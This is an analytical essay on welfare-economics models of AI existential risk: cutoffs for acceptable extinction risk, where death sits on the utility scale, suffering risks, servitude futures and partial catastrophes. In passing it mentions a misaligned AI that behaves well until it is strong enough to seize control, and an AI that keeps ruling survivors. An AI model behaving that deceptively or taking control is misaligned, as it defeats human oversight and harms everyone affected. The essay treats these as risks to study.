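This arithmetic doesn't matter if prosperity is infinitely good. With γ at 1 or below, a singularity gives survivors infinite welfare, and any finite outcome is worth zero as a share of it, so s and m are both zero. The planner then goes ahead if prosperity has any chance at all, whether the alternative is extinction, poverty or a finite amount of misery. Only an infinitely bad outcome could change this, and expected welfare would then be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

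Growiec and Prettner find the same thing without infinite consumption. At a risk aversion of 0.7 and a discount rate of 3%, it holds when the economy grows by 10% or more a year, because utility then grows at least as fast as discounting shrinks it. With those settings, their planner accepts any risk of immediate extinction short of certainty, and adding the delayed extinction doesn't change this.

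A very high ceiling on utility gives almost the same results as no ceiling. With γ = 1.01, Jones's cutoff for a singularity is 93.4%, so the status quo is worth only 6.6% of the good outcome. A 5% chance of the status quo therefore lowers the expected value by 4.7% of the good outcome's value, nearly as much as a 5% chance of extinction. On this scale, a pleasant life at today's standards is worth only slightly more than no life at all, which is a good reason to distrust the scale.

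### When two outcomes are enough

A two-outcome model gives the right answer if every bad future is worth about the same as extinction. The planner can then add up the probabilities of the bad futures and compare the total with 1 − s. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) sets welfare after a civilization-killing event to zero on the grounds that the true value need not be literally zero, "just very small relative to alternatives". That is correct for values slightly above or below zero. If half the probability of doom falls on survivable futures worth 5% as much as prosperity, Jones's 4.9% becomes 5.0%.

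That real bad futures lie so close to zero is a substantive claim, and writers on AI risk recognize this. The last premise of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is that the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, and the paper allows that people could question this. It also considers defining an existential catastrophe as any drastic fall in the expected value of the future. That definition needs a prior estimate of what the future is worth, and it has the strange consequence that learning the universe is smaller than expected could count as a catastrophe. Calling disempowerment existential does not supply a value for m, because a loss could be permanent and huge and still leave people with lives they are glad to have.

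Two outcomes are also enough if the bad futures with survivors are so improbable that π(1 − m) is tiny beside 1 − s. How improbable they must be depends on the cutoff. A 0.1% chance of the half-value future lowers the cutoff by 0.05 percentage points. That is negligible for Jones's 4.9%, about one hundredth of it, but it is almost a fifth of Growiec and Prettner's 0.28%. A planner who tolerates less extinction risk therefore has to account for less likely futures.

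Modelers have a fair case for leaving out the extra outcomes. Each one requires two more numbers, a probability and a value, and nobody has measured either. Growiec and Prettner know of no survey that has asked experts for even the four probabilities in their tree. Adding a third outcome with guessed numbers would also make the forces in Jones's models, such as the effect of a utility ceiling, harder to see without making them more certain. Bostrom similarly defends a different simplification, a single launch date, by arguing that the structure is clearer in the simple model and should carry over to messier cases.

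The case for leaving out a third outcome is strong for the qualitative findings, since the effect of risk aversion and the importance of lifespan both hold when one is included. It is much weaker for the cutoffs, because leaving an outcome out is also a guess. It assumes either that the outcome has no chance of happening (π = 0) or that it is equivalent to extinction (m = 0) or to prosperity (m = 1). A 5% chance of something half as good as prosperity is enough to halve the 4.9% cutoff.

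There is a cheaper repair than adding outcomes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, has only success and ruin, but it leaves the cost of ruin, D, as a free number. Its planner deploys once the prize reaches

V = (I + 2(1 − q)D) / q

where I is the investment, q is the chance of success and the 2 appears because both rivals suffer the ruin. Somebody who thinks that half of all ruins would do only half the damage can enter 0.75 × D and keep the rest of the model. The shortcut works as long as the mixture of ruins stays fixed, so it would fail for the two safety programs above.

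The good ending can be corrected in the same way. If the half-value outcome makes up one in twenty of the futures with survivors, those futures are worth 0.975 of prosperity on average. The ordinary two-outcome formula then gives 1 − 0.951/0.975, or about 2.5%, almost the same as the three-outcome answer. A two-outcome model is therefore sound if its good ending is an average over everything that could happen to survivors. Jones's good ending assumes a deliberately generous growth rate, so it is closer to the best case than to the average.

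## Where the models place death on the scale of welfare

Whether survivors raise or lower the extinction risk that a planner tolerates depends on whether their lives score above or below death. All of these models give death a score of zero, which Jones correctly calls a free choice. But it is easy to confuse this choice with the much stronger claim that every possible life scores above zero, which would mean that nothing worse than death could happen to anybody.

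### Why the zero itself is harmless

A planner who faces extinction with probability δ goes ahead with AI if

(1 − δ) × A + δ × D > S

where A is the welfare total of the good AI path, S is that of the status quo, and D is the score for death. Add 100 to all three scores and both sides rise by 100, so the decision stays the same. Death could just as well score −10 or a million. Solving for δ gives

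cutoff = (A − S) / (A − D)

The gain from AI is the difference in welfare between life with AI and life today, and the loss from extinction is the difference between life today and death. Adding the same amount to the welfare of all three states changes neither difference. Changing only the welfare assigned to death changes the loss, and a planner who places death far below today's life will tolerate very little risk.

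So the modeler needs evidence about the gap between death and ordinary life. Jones gets it from the price people put on their own safety, and from this he values a year of life at six years of consumption. With γ = 2, the part of utility that depends on consumption is −1/c, which is always negative. Without the added constant of 7, death, with a utility of zero, would therefore have higher utility than life at any level of consumption.

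The constant raises utility at every level of consumption, but utility still drops below zero if consumption falls far enough, and no rule in Jones's model prevents that. Growiec and Prettner set a floor on consumption, give life at the floor a utility of zero, and assume that nobody ever falls below it. They call non-negative utility "essential" because death scores zero, so if utility turned negative, extinction would raise the welfare total. The floor also keeps the yearly danger of extinction from turning negative in one of their formulas, where it rises with the logarithm of consumption. Bostrom, too, rules out negative values by requiring his quality-of-life weights to be positive.

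### Jones's line at $5,700 a year

Jones does not state the consumption level at which utility is zero, but it follows from his numbers. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is zero when c is one seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. This level changes a lot with risk aversion.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Utility at consumption c | Share of US average where life equals death | Dollars a year |
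|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 0.25% | $99 |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 14% | $5,700 |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 28% | $11,100 |
| 5 | 6.25 − 1/(4c⁴) | 45% | $17,900 |

A line at $5,700 a year is about $15.60 a day, which is five times the World Bank's line for extreme poverty and more than most of the world's people live on. Jones puts US living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed nations. At one fiftieth of US consumption, a year of life scores 7 − 50 = −43, against 6 for the average American. Even with 2% growth for ever, consumption in a country at that level would take 98 years to rise above the line. A planner acting for that country in Jones's single gamble would therefore give the status quo a lifetime total of −900 and prefer immediate extinction.

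Nobody should believe that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, and Jones doesn't claim it. He fits the curve to one fact about average Americans and extrapolates the rest. He also notes, following the economist Sherwin Rosen, that a year of life can't sensibly be worth less than a year's consumption, since anyone would give up that consumption to have the year. With γ = 2, his formula breaks this rule when consumption is below about $11,400 a year, twice the level at which it values a year of life at zero.

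None of this affects his published cutoffs, because consumption in all his scenarios starts at the US average and only rises. It matters when someone reuses the curve to value a bad future, such as a world in which everyone lives on about $11,000 a year forever. That world is worth half as much as prosperity at γ = 2 and almost exactly as much as extinction at γ = 3. Two people could therefore disagree about whether it is a mild disappointment or as bad as extinction only because they chose different values of γ, a curvature parameter that economists mostly estimate from decisions about saving and work.

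### A floor 47,000 times below today

Growiec and Prettner write utility as

u(C) = (C^(1 − θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where θ is risk aversion and C is consumption as a multiple of the floor. At C = 1 the utility is zero. They say that the starting level of C is today's consumption, but they never give the number. Their results reveal it, though. With log utility, the risk cutoff works out as

cutoff = (AI growth − normal growth) / (discount rate × log C₀ + AI growth)

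where C₀ is starting consumption. For AI growth of 30%, normal growth of 1.75% and a discount rate of 3%, they report a cutoff of 0.4536. That makes log C₀ equal to 10.76, and C₀ about 47,000.

A separate calculation in the same paper provides a check on this. Growiec and Prettner report that, with log utility, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption, which leaves people with a fraction 0.1255 of their consumption. Their formula for that fraction, exp(−0.1 × (log C₀ + 10)), gives the same result when C₀ = 47,000. This starting value also reproduces the 0.28% cutoff at a risk aversion of 1.5 and the cutoff of one in 87,000 at a risk aversion of 2.

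Average American consumption is somewhere above $40,000 a year, so my guess is that the most likely explanation is that C₀ is in dollars and the floor is one dollar a year. If so, the results depend on the unit. Counting consumption in thousands of dollars would put C₀ at 47 and raise the 0.28% cutoff to about 9%. Growiec and Prettner describe the floor as a subsistence threshold below which people die, and they say that dividing by it makes the utility function independent of the choice of units. That is true only if the threshold is a real subsistence level.

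Such a low floor makes life enormously valuable. Jones's formula for the value of a year of life, applied to this utility function, gives

- about 11 years of consumption at a risk aversion of 1,
- about 430 at 1.5,
- about 47,000 at 2.

Jones values a year of life at 6 years of consumption in every case. If it were valued at 430 years of consumption, then at $40,000 a year, one year of life would be worth $17 million, and the life of someone with 40 years left would be worth nearly $700 million. US agencies use about $10 million for a whole life. At a risk aversion of 2, a single year of life would be worth $1.9 billion. People don't behave as if their lives were worth that much, since they would then rarely accept the risk of travelling by car.

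The floor also leaves very little room for improvement. At a risk aversion of 2, utility runs from 0 at the floor to a ceiling of 1. A person with today's consumption already has 0.99998, and a person with one fiftieth of that consumption has 0.999. Explosive growth can therefore add at most 0.00002 to a year of the first person's life and about 0.001 to a year of the second's, while extinction takes away nearly 1 from both. By contrast, on Jones's scale for the same risk aversion, an American today has 6 out of a possible 7.

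This table uses Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates and changes only the point where life equals death, to show how much of the caution comes from the floor. The two lower rows are new calculations.

| Where life equals death | Cutoff at risk aversion 1 | At 1.5 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/47,000 of today's consumption (Growiec and Prettner) | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| 1/50 of today's consumption | 68% | 8.8% | 1.1% |
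| Wherever makes a year of life worth 6 years of consumption (Jones) | 59% | 16% | 7.8% |

At the risk aversion that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, giving life the value that Jones uses raises the planner's cutoff for the risk of doom from 0.28% to 16%, a more than 50-fold increase. They list industry leaders' estimates of that risk as 10–25%, so with the higher cutoff the planner's answer depends on whose estimate one believes. The lower cutoff is far below all of these estimates, so it hardly matters which estimate one uses.

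Moving the zero can also lower the highest acceptable extinction risk. In Jones's single gamble with γ = 2, that risk falls from 4.9% to one in 141,000 if welfare reaches zero at 1/47,000 of today's consumption and everything else stays the same. AI still adds 17 points of welfare, but extinction now destroys more than two million.

Growiec and Prettner warn that their utility function uses one number to set both how people smooth consumption over time and how much existential risk they accept, which they call "uncharted territory". Their policy conclusion is more robust than their cutoffs. They base it on the log case, where valuing a year of life at 6 years of consumption only lowers the 87.5% to about 80%. That is still far more than anybody spends on AI safety.

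### Lives that people rate below death

A floor that low implies that poverty never makes life worse than death. This is more plausible than a floor of $5,700 a year, because poor people want to live. But a life can go badly for reasons other than low consumption. Growiec and Prettner list a dystopia under AI rule among the side effects of growth, and they suggest that an AI might switch itself off because it expects negative utility, yet the people in their welfare totals never have negative utility.

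Health economists routinely measure states worse than death. Bostrom's quality weights resemble those in the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in full health as 1 and being dead as 0. To get the QALY weights, researchers describe health states to members of the public, often using the EQ-5D questionnaire, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. They ask how many years of full health would be as good as ten years in each state. If respondents would rather die than live in a state, the interviewer asks how many healthy years would have to follow a spell in it to make the whole period better than dying at once. The more years they say they would need, the further below zero the state's weight falls.

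The public rates some lives below death, but how many, and how far below, depends heavily on how researchers ask. In the British values from the 1990s, where death scores zero, the worst state scores −0.594 and about a third of the 243 possible states score below zero. The raw answers in that study could go as low as −39, and the researchers rescaled them so that none went below −1. In a later set for England, based on a newer questionnaire and different methods, the worst state scores −0.285 and only about one state in twenty scores below zero.

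Bostrom's positive weights therefore cover a narrower range than the tool they resemble. His calculations with diminishing returns to lifespan have the same limit, because they raise each person's total of quality-adjusted years to a fractional power, which is undefined for a negative total. An exponential function could take a negative total, but he uses one only as a robustness check because the power function usually fits survey answers better.

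Writers on AI call the most extreme futures of this kind suffering risks, or s-risks. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), described them as risks of suffering on a scale that far exceeds everything that has happened on Earth so far. Tobias Baumann, in *S-risks: An introduction* (2017), distinguished suffering that somebody intends, suffering that is a by-product of something else, as in factory farming, and suffering that occurs in nature without anyone's involvement. Digital minds matter a great deal in this literature, because software that could suffer would be easy to copy.

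An s-risk concerns the total amount of suffering, so it can arise even where the average life is good. If ten billion people live at 6 on Jones's scale and one billion live at −30, the average is 2.7. A planner who adds up welfare would prefer this world to an empty one, but someone who gives suffering more weight than happiness might not. A model with one representative consumer can't distinguish this world from one where everyone lives at 2.7, because it includes only the average.

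### Servitude as a fourth possibility

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called cousin_it objected that it compares only three futures: life as usual, long life for everyone, and death for everyone. He said it leaves out a fourth, in which an AI does something much worse than killing people, such as holding large numbers of them in inescapable servitude. He thinks this is a typical result of a near miss, in which engineers make an AI obedient, but only to a few powerful people, who can then dominate everyone else forever.

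One reader assumed that Bostrom had left out futures worse than death on purpose. Bostrom restricts the paper to what he calls mundane considerations and sets aside arcane ones, such as simulation theory, aliens, theology and digital minds with moral status. Another commenter replied that fates worse than death "are hardly arcane", since they happen every day, and that medicine able to keep a body young for centuries could also be used to hurt it for centuries. This seems right, at least for human victims. Large-scale suffering in software would count as arcane under Bostrom's definition, but a tyrant using medicine to prolong human suffering would not.

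In Bostrom's simplest model, a successful launch gives people 1,400 years of life instead of 40. If nobody dies in the launch, but there is some probability that those 1,400 years are as bad as life today is good, the launch still raises expected welfare unless that probability is above about 49%. If the bad years are ten times as bad as life today is good, the limit drops to about 9%. In the same model, he accepts a risk of death of up to 97%. The servitude objection therefore seriously weakens his conclusion only for someone who thinks terrible servitude is fairly likely or its misery very intense.

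The other commenters mostly disputed the likelihood. One pointed out that the economic reason for servitude disappears once machines do every job better than people. That leaves cruelty and indifference, and he thought most powerful people were merely selfish and would happily help the poor if it cost them almost nothing. He imagined a ruler giving everyone luxury and brainwashing them to be grateful. The pessimists replied that powerful people also enjoy dominance for its own sake, and that people's treatment of animals shows how a stronger group treats a weaker one that can't object. Neither side offered a probability. The argument about machines is a good one against servitude for profit, but it hardly applies to rulers who want servants for status.

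Another reply is that people who live through terrible things usually want to go on living, and there is decent medical evidence for this. Tsevat and colleagues (1998), whom Bostrom cites, asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much time they would give up for excellent health. On average, the patients valued a year in their current state at 9.7 months of excellent health. Members of the public who only imagine an illness tend to rate it as worse than patients who have it do, so the negative EQ-5D scores may overstate how bad those lives are for the people living them.

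This evidence should make modelers slower to score a future below death just because it looks dreadful to us now. Some futures could still be worse than death, since some people in great pain do prefer to die. The evidence is most reliable when people are free to say what they want. The commenters' darker scenarios include rulers who alter their subjects' minds, and a person whom a ruler has engineered to feel grateful can't give useful testimony about whether her life is worth living.

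### One death and the end of humanity

A last objection is that extinction kills everyone alive at the time and also prevents later generations from being born. If so, there is no reason for the models to score extinction at zero just because they score one person's death at zero.

The figure of six years of consumption in Jones's calibration comes from small risks to individuals, such as a dangerous road, that leave everybody else alive. Growiec and Prettner give a reason to doubt that such a figure applies to the whole species. A person can hedge against death by having children, but humanity has no equivalent hedge, so evolution should have made people more averse to a risk that hits everyone at once than to the same risk spread independently across individuals.

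They argue that extra aversion to extinction would add to the discount rate, which they vary anyway. That may work for a danger that continues year after year, but it fails for a one-off risk at the moment of takeover. In their own results for a risk aversion of 1.5 and 30% growth, raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% raises the tolerated chance of immediate extinction from 0.22% to 0.28%. If extra aversion worked like a higher discount rate, a planner more averse to extinction would accept a higher chance of it.

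A commenter on Bostrom's post proposed a thought experiment that separates the two losses. Suppose that everyone in the world became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Nobody dies early, so Bostrom's count of life-years registers no loss at all. The commenter was sure that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom answered that governments actually spend far more on their current citizens than on future generations, and that he was working out the consequences of one moral view without endorsing it as the whole truth. Another participant cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people who got the question in its plainest form did not find extinction uniquely bad. (More of them did when the researchers asked them to consider the long-run consequences.)

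Jones's single gamble already counts people not yet born, because births offset part of the discount rate. Someone who thinks the end of humanity is a loss beyond that of all the individual lives could score extinction below zero. If it scores −1, as far below zero as prosperity is above it, the 4.9% cutoff falls to 2.4%. A future of universal misery that also scores −1 is then as bad as extinction, whereas it was much worse when extinction scored zero. A person could consistently prefer death to a life in servitude and still prefer that humanity survive in servitude rather than go extinct.

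## Catastrophes that kill some people but not everyone

The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed 4 or 5% of the people in Europe and the United States but, as *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) points out, hardly reduced survivors' consumption. AI could cause a disaster of that size, for instance by helping someone build a virus. A model that represents catastrophe only as a single probability of extinction leaves out such disasters.

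A severity distribution makes room for such events. It lists the possible disasters, with the probability of each, the share of people who die in it and the harm it does to survivors. Let f be the share who die and q the survivors' welfare as a fraction of what prosperity would have given them. In Jones's single gamble with γ = 2, the planner goes ahead if

average of (1 − f) × q > 0.951

The average covers every outcome, including the good one, where f is 0 and q is 1. The 0.951 is the value of the status quo as a share of the value of prosperity.

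### When only the average death toll matters

If disasters never hurt the survivors, q is always 1, and the planner goes ahead as long as the average f is below 4.9%. A 1% chance of extinction counts the same as a 10% chance of losing 10% of people, since both have an average of 1%. Only the average matters, so a model with one probability gives the right answer. Jones concedes that his planner is therefore indifferent between a 10% death toll and a 10% chance of extinction, because "both involve a 10% chance of dying". This is reasonable for somebody who counts only people now alive.

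Jones's planner also counts people not yet born but still rates the two risks as equal, because Jones assumes a constant birth rate. If a tenth of the population dies, a tenth fewer babies are born in every later year, and the population never catches up. Real populations often do catch up, as Europe's did after the Black Death, although it took more than a century.

### People who would have been born

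In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. He argued that the Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years, so the few thousand years of civilization so far may be a tiny fraction of its whole history, which only the war that kills everyone would cut off.

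How much a planner agrees with Parfit depends on the discount rate. Suppose the population would otherwise have stayed constant, that survivors live as well as before, and that their numbers grow by 1% a year until they reach the old level. After a loss of 99%, recovery takes about 460 years. The table gives the share of all future welfare that each disaster destroys.

| Discount rate | 10% of people die | 99% die | Everyone dies |
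|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.1% a year | 0.05% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.01% a year | 0.005% | 3.5% | 100% |

A planner with a 2% discount rate sees almost no difference between Parfit's two wars, while at 0.01% the difference is nearly all of future welfare. But even at 2%, the planner no longer treats Jones's two risks alike. If the population regrows at 1% a year, the share of future welfare lost equals the square of the share of people who die. A 10% chance of losing 10% of people therefore has an expected loss of 0.1% of future welfare, compared with 1% for a 1% chance of extinction.

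The numbers in the first column are too small because the calculation lets new people make up for dead ones. If a tenth of humanity died and births restored the total within eleven years, this planner would record a 1% loss, but few survivors would agree that the loss was that small. I expect most people care about both the deaths and the missing generations, which puts them somewhere between this planner and Jones's.

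### Poorer survivors and broken recoveries

Martin and Pindyck compare disasters that kill people with disasters that make them poorer by converting deaths into lost consumption. They value a life at seven times a person's lifetime consumption, a mid-range estimate from studies of the risks people accept at work and elsewhere. With risk aversion of 2, an event that kills a random 5% of people is as bad as a permanent 26% cut in everybody's consumption. (Jones's multiple of six gives 23%.) An event that kills 10% is as bad as a 41% cut. They warn that the value of a life is estimated from choices about small risks, and that people would pay much more to avoid a high chance of death, so 26% is probably an underestimate for a disaster in which any one person is likely to die.

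Many disasters would do both kinds of damage. The next table uses Jones's single gamble with γ = 2 and gives AI a 20% chance of causing a disaster that kills 10% of people. Expected deaths are 2% of people in every row, and the rows differ only in what happens to the survivors. The planner accepts an average loss of up to 4.9%.

| What happens to the survivors | Average loss | Planner's decision |
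|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and growth continues at 10% a year | 2.0% | Go ahead |
| Consumption halves, then grows at 10% | 2.4% | Go ahead |
| Consumption halves, then grows at 2% | 4.2% | Go ahead, narrowly |
| Consumption halves and never grows again | 6.8% | Refuse |

Losing the ability to grow matters a lot, but losing half of consumption matters little if rapid growth resumes, because people are soon back near the utility ceiling. A severity distribution based only on the death toll would leave out most of the difference between these rows.

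It is hard to say which row an AI disaster would resemble. After the 1918 pandemic, survivors carried on much as before, and some economic historians argue that plagues made survivors better off by leaving each of them more land. But an economy that depended on AI to run its factories could lose far more than workers. Growiec and Prettner's scenario where the AI stops working is closer to the last row.

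### Deaths that come together

Someone might fear one disaster that kills a million people more than a million accidents that each kill one person, even if the disaster did no harm to survivors and they had no interest in future generations. Evolution may explain why. Suppose that in each generation of a family, luck either raises a member's number of descendants by half or cuts it by half, with equal odds. If luck strikes each member separately, a large family stays about the same size. If the same luck strikes everyone at once, a good generation followed by a bad one leaves 1.5 × 0.5, or 75%, of the original number. After twenty generations, a typical family has shrunk to about 6% of its original size.

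Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, found that shared risk of this kind favors people who discount the future more heavily than separate risks would warrant. Shared risk doesn't always harm a lineage, though. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, gave conditions under which shared risk to fertility at young ages speeds up population growth.

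Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, apply the distinction to extinction. A purely selfish person who faces a 1% yearly risk of her own death and a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction discounts the future at about 1.1% a year, because she treats both risks alike. Someone who values her descendants' lives as much as her own, in a family of constant size, discounts only for the 0.1% extinction risk, because children replace the relatives who die. Growiec and Prettner's paradox is that people who come to believe extinction is more likely become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

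The paradox that greater danger can make prevention less attractive has an acknowledged exception for measures that people trust to lower the risk, which seems to me to cover most of what anyone would propose. The size of the effect also depends on how the measure works. If people discount the future by 2% a year out of impatience, on top of the extinction risk, and welfare is the same every year, halving the yearly risk raises the value of the future by 2.4% when the risk starts at 0.1% and by 20% when it starts at 1%. Greater danger then makes prevention much more attractive. The paradox holds only for measures that remove a fixed amount of risk. Cutting the risk by 0.05 percentage points raises the value of the future by 2.4% at the lower starting risk and by 1.7% at the higher one.

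Fairness can conflict with avoiding shared disasters, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose a planner must choose between certain death for one of two people, identified in advance, and an independent 50% risk of death for each. Expected deaths are the same. Most people find the second option fairer, but it carries a 25% chance that both die. A planner who always prefers to share risk equally must therefore accept a greater chance of large death tolls. Because these reasons conflict, I have more confidence in the direction of an aversion to correlated deaths than in any estimate of its size.

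### Why disasters cannot be judged one at a time

A severity distribution usually covers several dangers, and Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that deciding separately whether each one is worth the cost of preventing can go wrong. In their simplest example, two disasters will each halve consumption at some future date. Society can avert either one by giving up 35% of its consumption, both today and at that date. With risk aversion of 2, people would give up as much as 40% to avert one of them, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own.

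Yet society should avert only one. Welfare in the example is −5 if society does nothing, −4.62 if it averts one disaster and −4.73 if it averts both (the utility function makes these numbers negative, and higher is better). The first sacrifice leaves people poorer, so a second sacrifice of 35% to avert the other disaster hurts them more than it helps.

The other disaster also raises the amount people will pay to avert the first. They would give up 33% if the first were the only disaster, but 40% when there is a second, because they then expect to be poorer and any consumption they can save is worth more to them.

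The general rule is that benefits add while costs multiply. Let w be the largest share of consumption that people would permanently give up to avert a disaster, and τ the share that averting it actually costs. Martin and Pindyck convert both into utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1 − γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1 − γ) − 1

Society should then avert the set of disasters that maximizes (1 + the sum of the Bs) divided by (the product of the 1 + Ks). Suppose γ is 3, and people would give up 60% of consumption to avert disaster X, which costs 20% to avert, and 20% to avert disaster Y, which costs 10% to avert. The ratio is 4.0 for averting X alone and 3.5 for averting both. Once X is averted, averting Y is worth only 4.3% of the remaining consumption, less than half its cost.

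Growiec and Prettner's log-utility planner would give up 87.5% of consumption for safety. Even if that figure is right for AI considered alone, it can't be added to a similar figure for pandemics or nuclear war.

The 2015 model includes only losses of consumption, and the later paper adds deaths. The later paper's pre-COVID-19 calibration gave a 14% chance that a pandemic in the next 20 years would kill at least 4% of people, or 26% if pandemics had become twice as frequent, as some epidemiologists' work suggested. In the published version, Martin and Pindyck (2021) estimate that society would be willing to pay 10% or more of consumption every year to avoid major pandemics, partly because of the background risk of economic collapse.

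### Tails so fat that the average is infinite

The economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens when nobody knows how bad the worst cases could be. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that limited data leave a distribution with a fat tail, in which probability falls slowly as outcomes get worse. The harm from those outcomes rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under his assumptions, the harm rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite. This result, which Weitzman called the dismal theorem, implies that society should pay almost any price today to secure that unit.

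A simple case shows the mechanism. Suppose a catastrophe leaves people with a share z of their consumption, and every value of z between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With risk aversion of 2, the harm depends on 1/z. Very small values of z are rare, but 1/z is so large there that its average is infinite. (Weitzman's own distribution has an even fatter tail.)

William Nordhaus gave the best-known reply in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He pointed out that the theorem depends not only on the fat tail but also on utility falling without limit as consumption approaches zero. If utility did fall that way, people would pay an unlimited amount to avoid even a minute chance of having nothing. But people drive cars and take dangerous jobs, so they evidently think the worst that can happen to them is only finitely bad.

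All the AI models give death a finite score, which incorporates Nordhaus's reply. If nothing worse than death can happen, the loss from the catastrophe above is then finite. On Jones's scale with γ = 2, an average American loses 1.9 of the 6 points that a year is worth.

Weitzman anticipated a limit of this kind and objected that the answer would then depend heavily on where the limit is. He was partly right. If life equals death only at Growiec and Prettner's floor, 1/47,000 of today's consumption, the loss from the same catastrophe is 10.8 points. With a fatter tail, in which half of all catastrophes leave people less than a quarter of their consumption, moving the floor raises the loss from 3.3 points to 432. So a modeler who uses a fat-tailed distribution has to justify the score for death as carefully as the probabilities.

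### Damage that some industries cannot undo

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, treats adoption as a gradual choice instead of a yes-or-no one. Each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that is more productive and improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster eventually reveals this and damages the sectors that use it. Some of them can go back to the old technology, but others cannot and keep suffering the damage.

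Each quiet year makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. A sector should switch once its yearly gain is larger than

(belief that the technology is dangerous) × (yearly chance that the danger shows itself) × (chance of getting stuck) × (damage if stuck)

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the initial belief that the technology is dangerous is 20%, and any danger has a 10% chance of becoming apparent each year. Switching raises a sector's output by 1%, and getting stuck costs two years of output in total. A sector with a 10% chance of getting stuck should switch now. One with a 50% chance should wait about eight years, until the belief has halved to 10%, and one that could never go back should wait about sixteen. The recommendation is therefore to adopt gradually, starting where mistakes are easiest to undo.

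When a catastrophe would kill some people but not everyone, faster growth can be a reason for more caution, whereas in Jones's models it always raises the acceptable risk. Acemoglu and Lensman find that if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because the potential damage also grows faster.

The model's treatment of learning is its weak point as a guide to AI takeover. Years without a catastrophe are good evidence against dangers that show up at random, such as misuse or accidents, but much weaker evidence against a misaligned AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to act. Until then, those years would look the same as they would with a safe AI.

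### Misuse, accidents and preparing to recover

Growiec and Prettner's figures leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and a severity distribution shows how much these could matter. A 10% chance that AI helps somebody start a pandemic that kills 5% of people has the same expected death toll as a 0.5% chance of extinction. That is about a tenth of Jones's 4.9% limit, but it exceeds the 0.28% that Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept, so their planner would refuse the AI even if takeover were impossible.

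If we include future people and assume the population regrows, the pandemic matters much less. By the squared rule, it reduces future welfare by 0.025%, one twentieth as much as the 0.5% chance of extinction does. People who agree on every probability may therefore still disagree about whether to prioritize misuse or takeover, because they disagree about whether later generations make up for the dead.

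In AI policy, "catastrophe" also covers events far smaller than extinction. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as catastrophic. Four million deaths is 0.05% of humanity, so on expected deaths alone, 2,000 such events would equal one extinction. Chin traces step by step how misuse, loss of control and other dangers could each lead to harm, but gives no probabilities or death tolls. A modeler would have to supply those numbers to turn such pathways into a severity distribution. Forecasters who give separate figures for catastrophe and for extinction provide two points on that distribution.

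If some disasters leave survivors, it also makes sense to prepare for the aftermath. In a model where the only outcomes are extinction and prosperity, food stocks, spare vaccine factories and the skills to run an economy without AI are worth nothing, because extinction leaves nobody to use them. With risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar is worth nine times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a third of its earlier level. If the chance of such a fall is 20%, a dollar's worth of supplies that lasts until then is worth $1.80 to the planner, before discounting.

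The ability to recover can be worth even more. In the earlier table of survivors' fates, restoring 2% growth after the disaster lowers the average loss from 6.8% to 4.2%. The planner values this as much as removing 2.6 percentage points of extinction risk, and it is enough to make the planner accept instead of refuse. These preparations work best against pandemics, accidents and an AI that breaks down. They would do little against an AI that stayed in control afterwards, because the survivors could rebuild only what it allowed.

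## What consumption leaves out of a person's welfare

An AI that stayed in control after a disaster might give people better food, housing and medicine than they have now but decide everything else for them. Jones makes utility depend only on consumption, so his formula gives that life the same score as an equally rich one in which people choose their own work, laws and leaders. If consumption follows the same path in both futures, total utility is the same for any risk aversion and any discount rate.

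Jones derives his ceiling of 7 from what people pay to avoid dying. People who pay for safer cars want to keep everything in their lives, including their friends and their freedom, so the 7 already includes the value of control. But he keeps it constant, so he assumes that AI leaves every source of welfare other than consumption unchanged. That assumption is much less reasonable for a technology that might take over the running of society than it was for electricity.

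### A term for control

One way to repair the formula is to let people lose part of the 7. With γ = 2,

utility = 7 − 1/c − κ(1 − a)

Here a is agency, which runs from 0, no control, to 1, the control people have today. The weight κ (kappa) is the utility a person loses when a falls from 1 to 0. This term is an illustration and doesn't come from Jones's model or any other published model.

An average American today still scores 6, and infinite consumption without control scores 7 − κ. Halving today's consumption, from $40,000 to $20,000 a year, lowers the score by one point. Someone who thinks that losing all control would be as bad as halving her consumption has a κ of 1, so for her infinite consumption without control is no better than life today.

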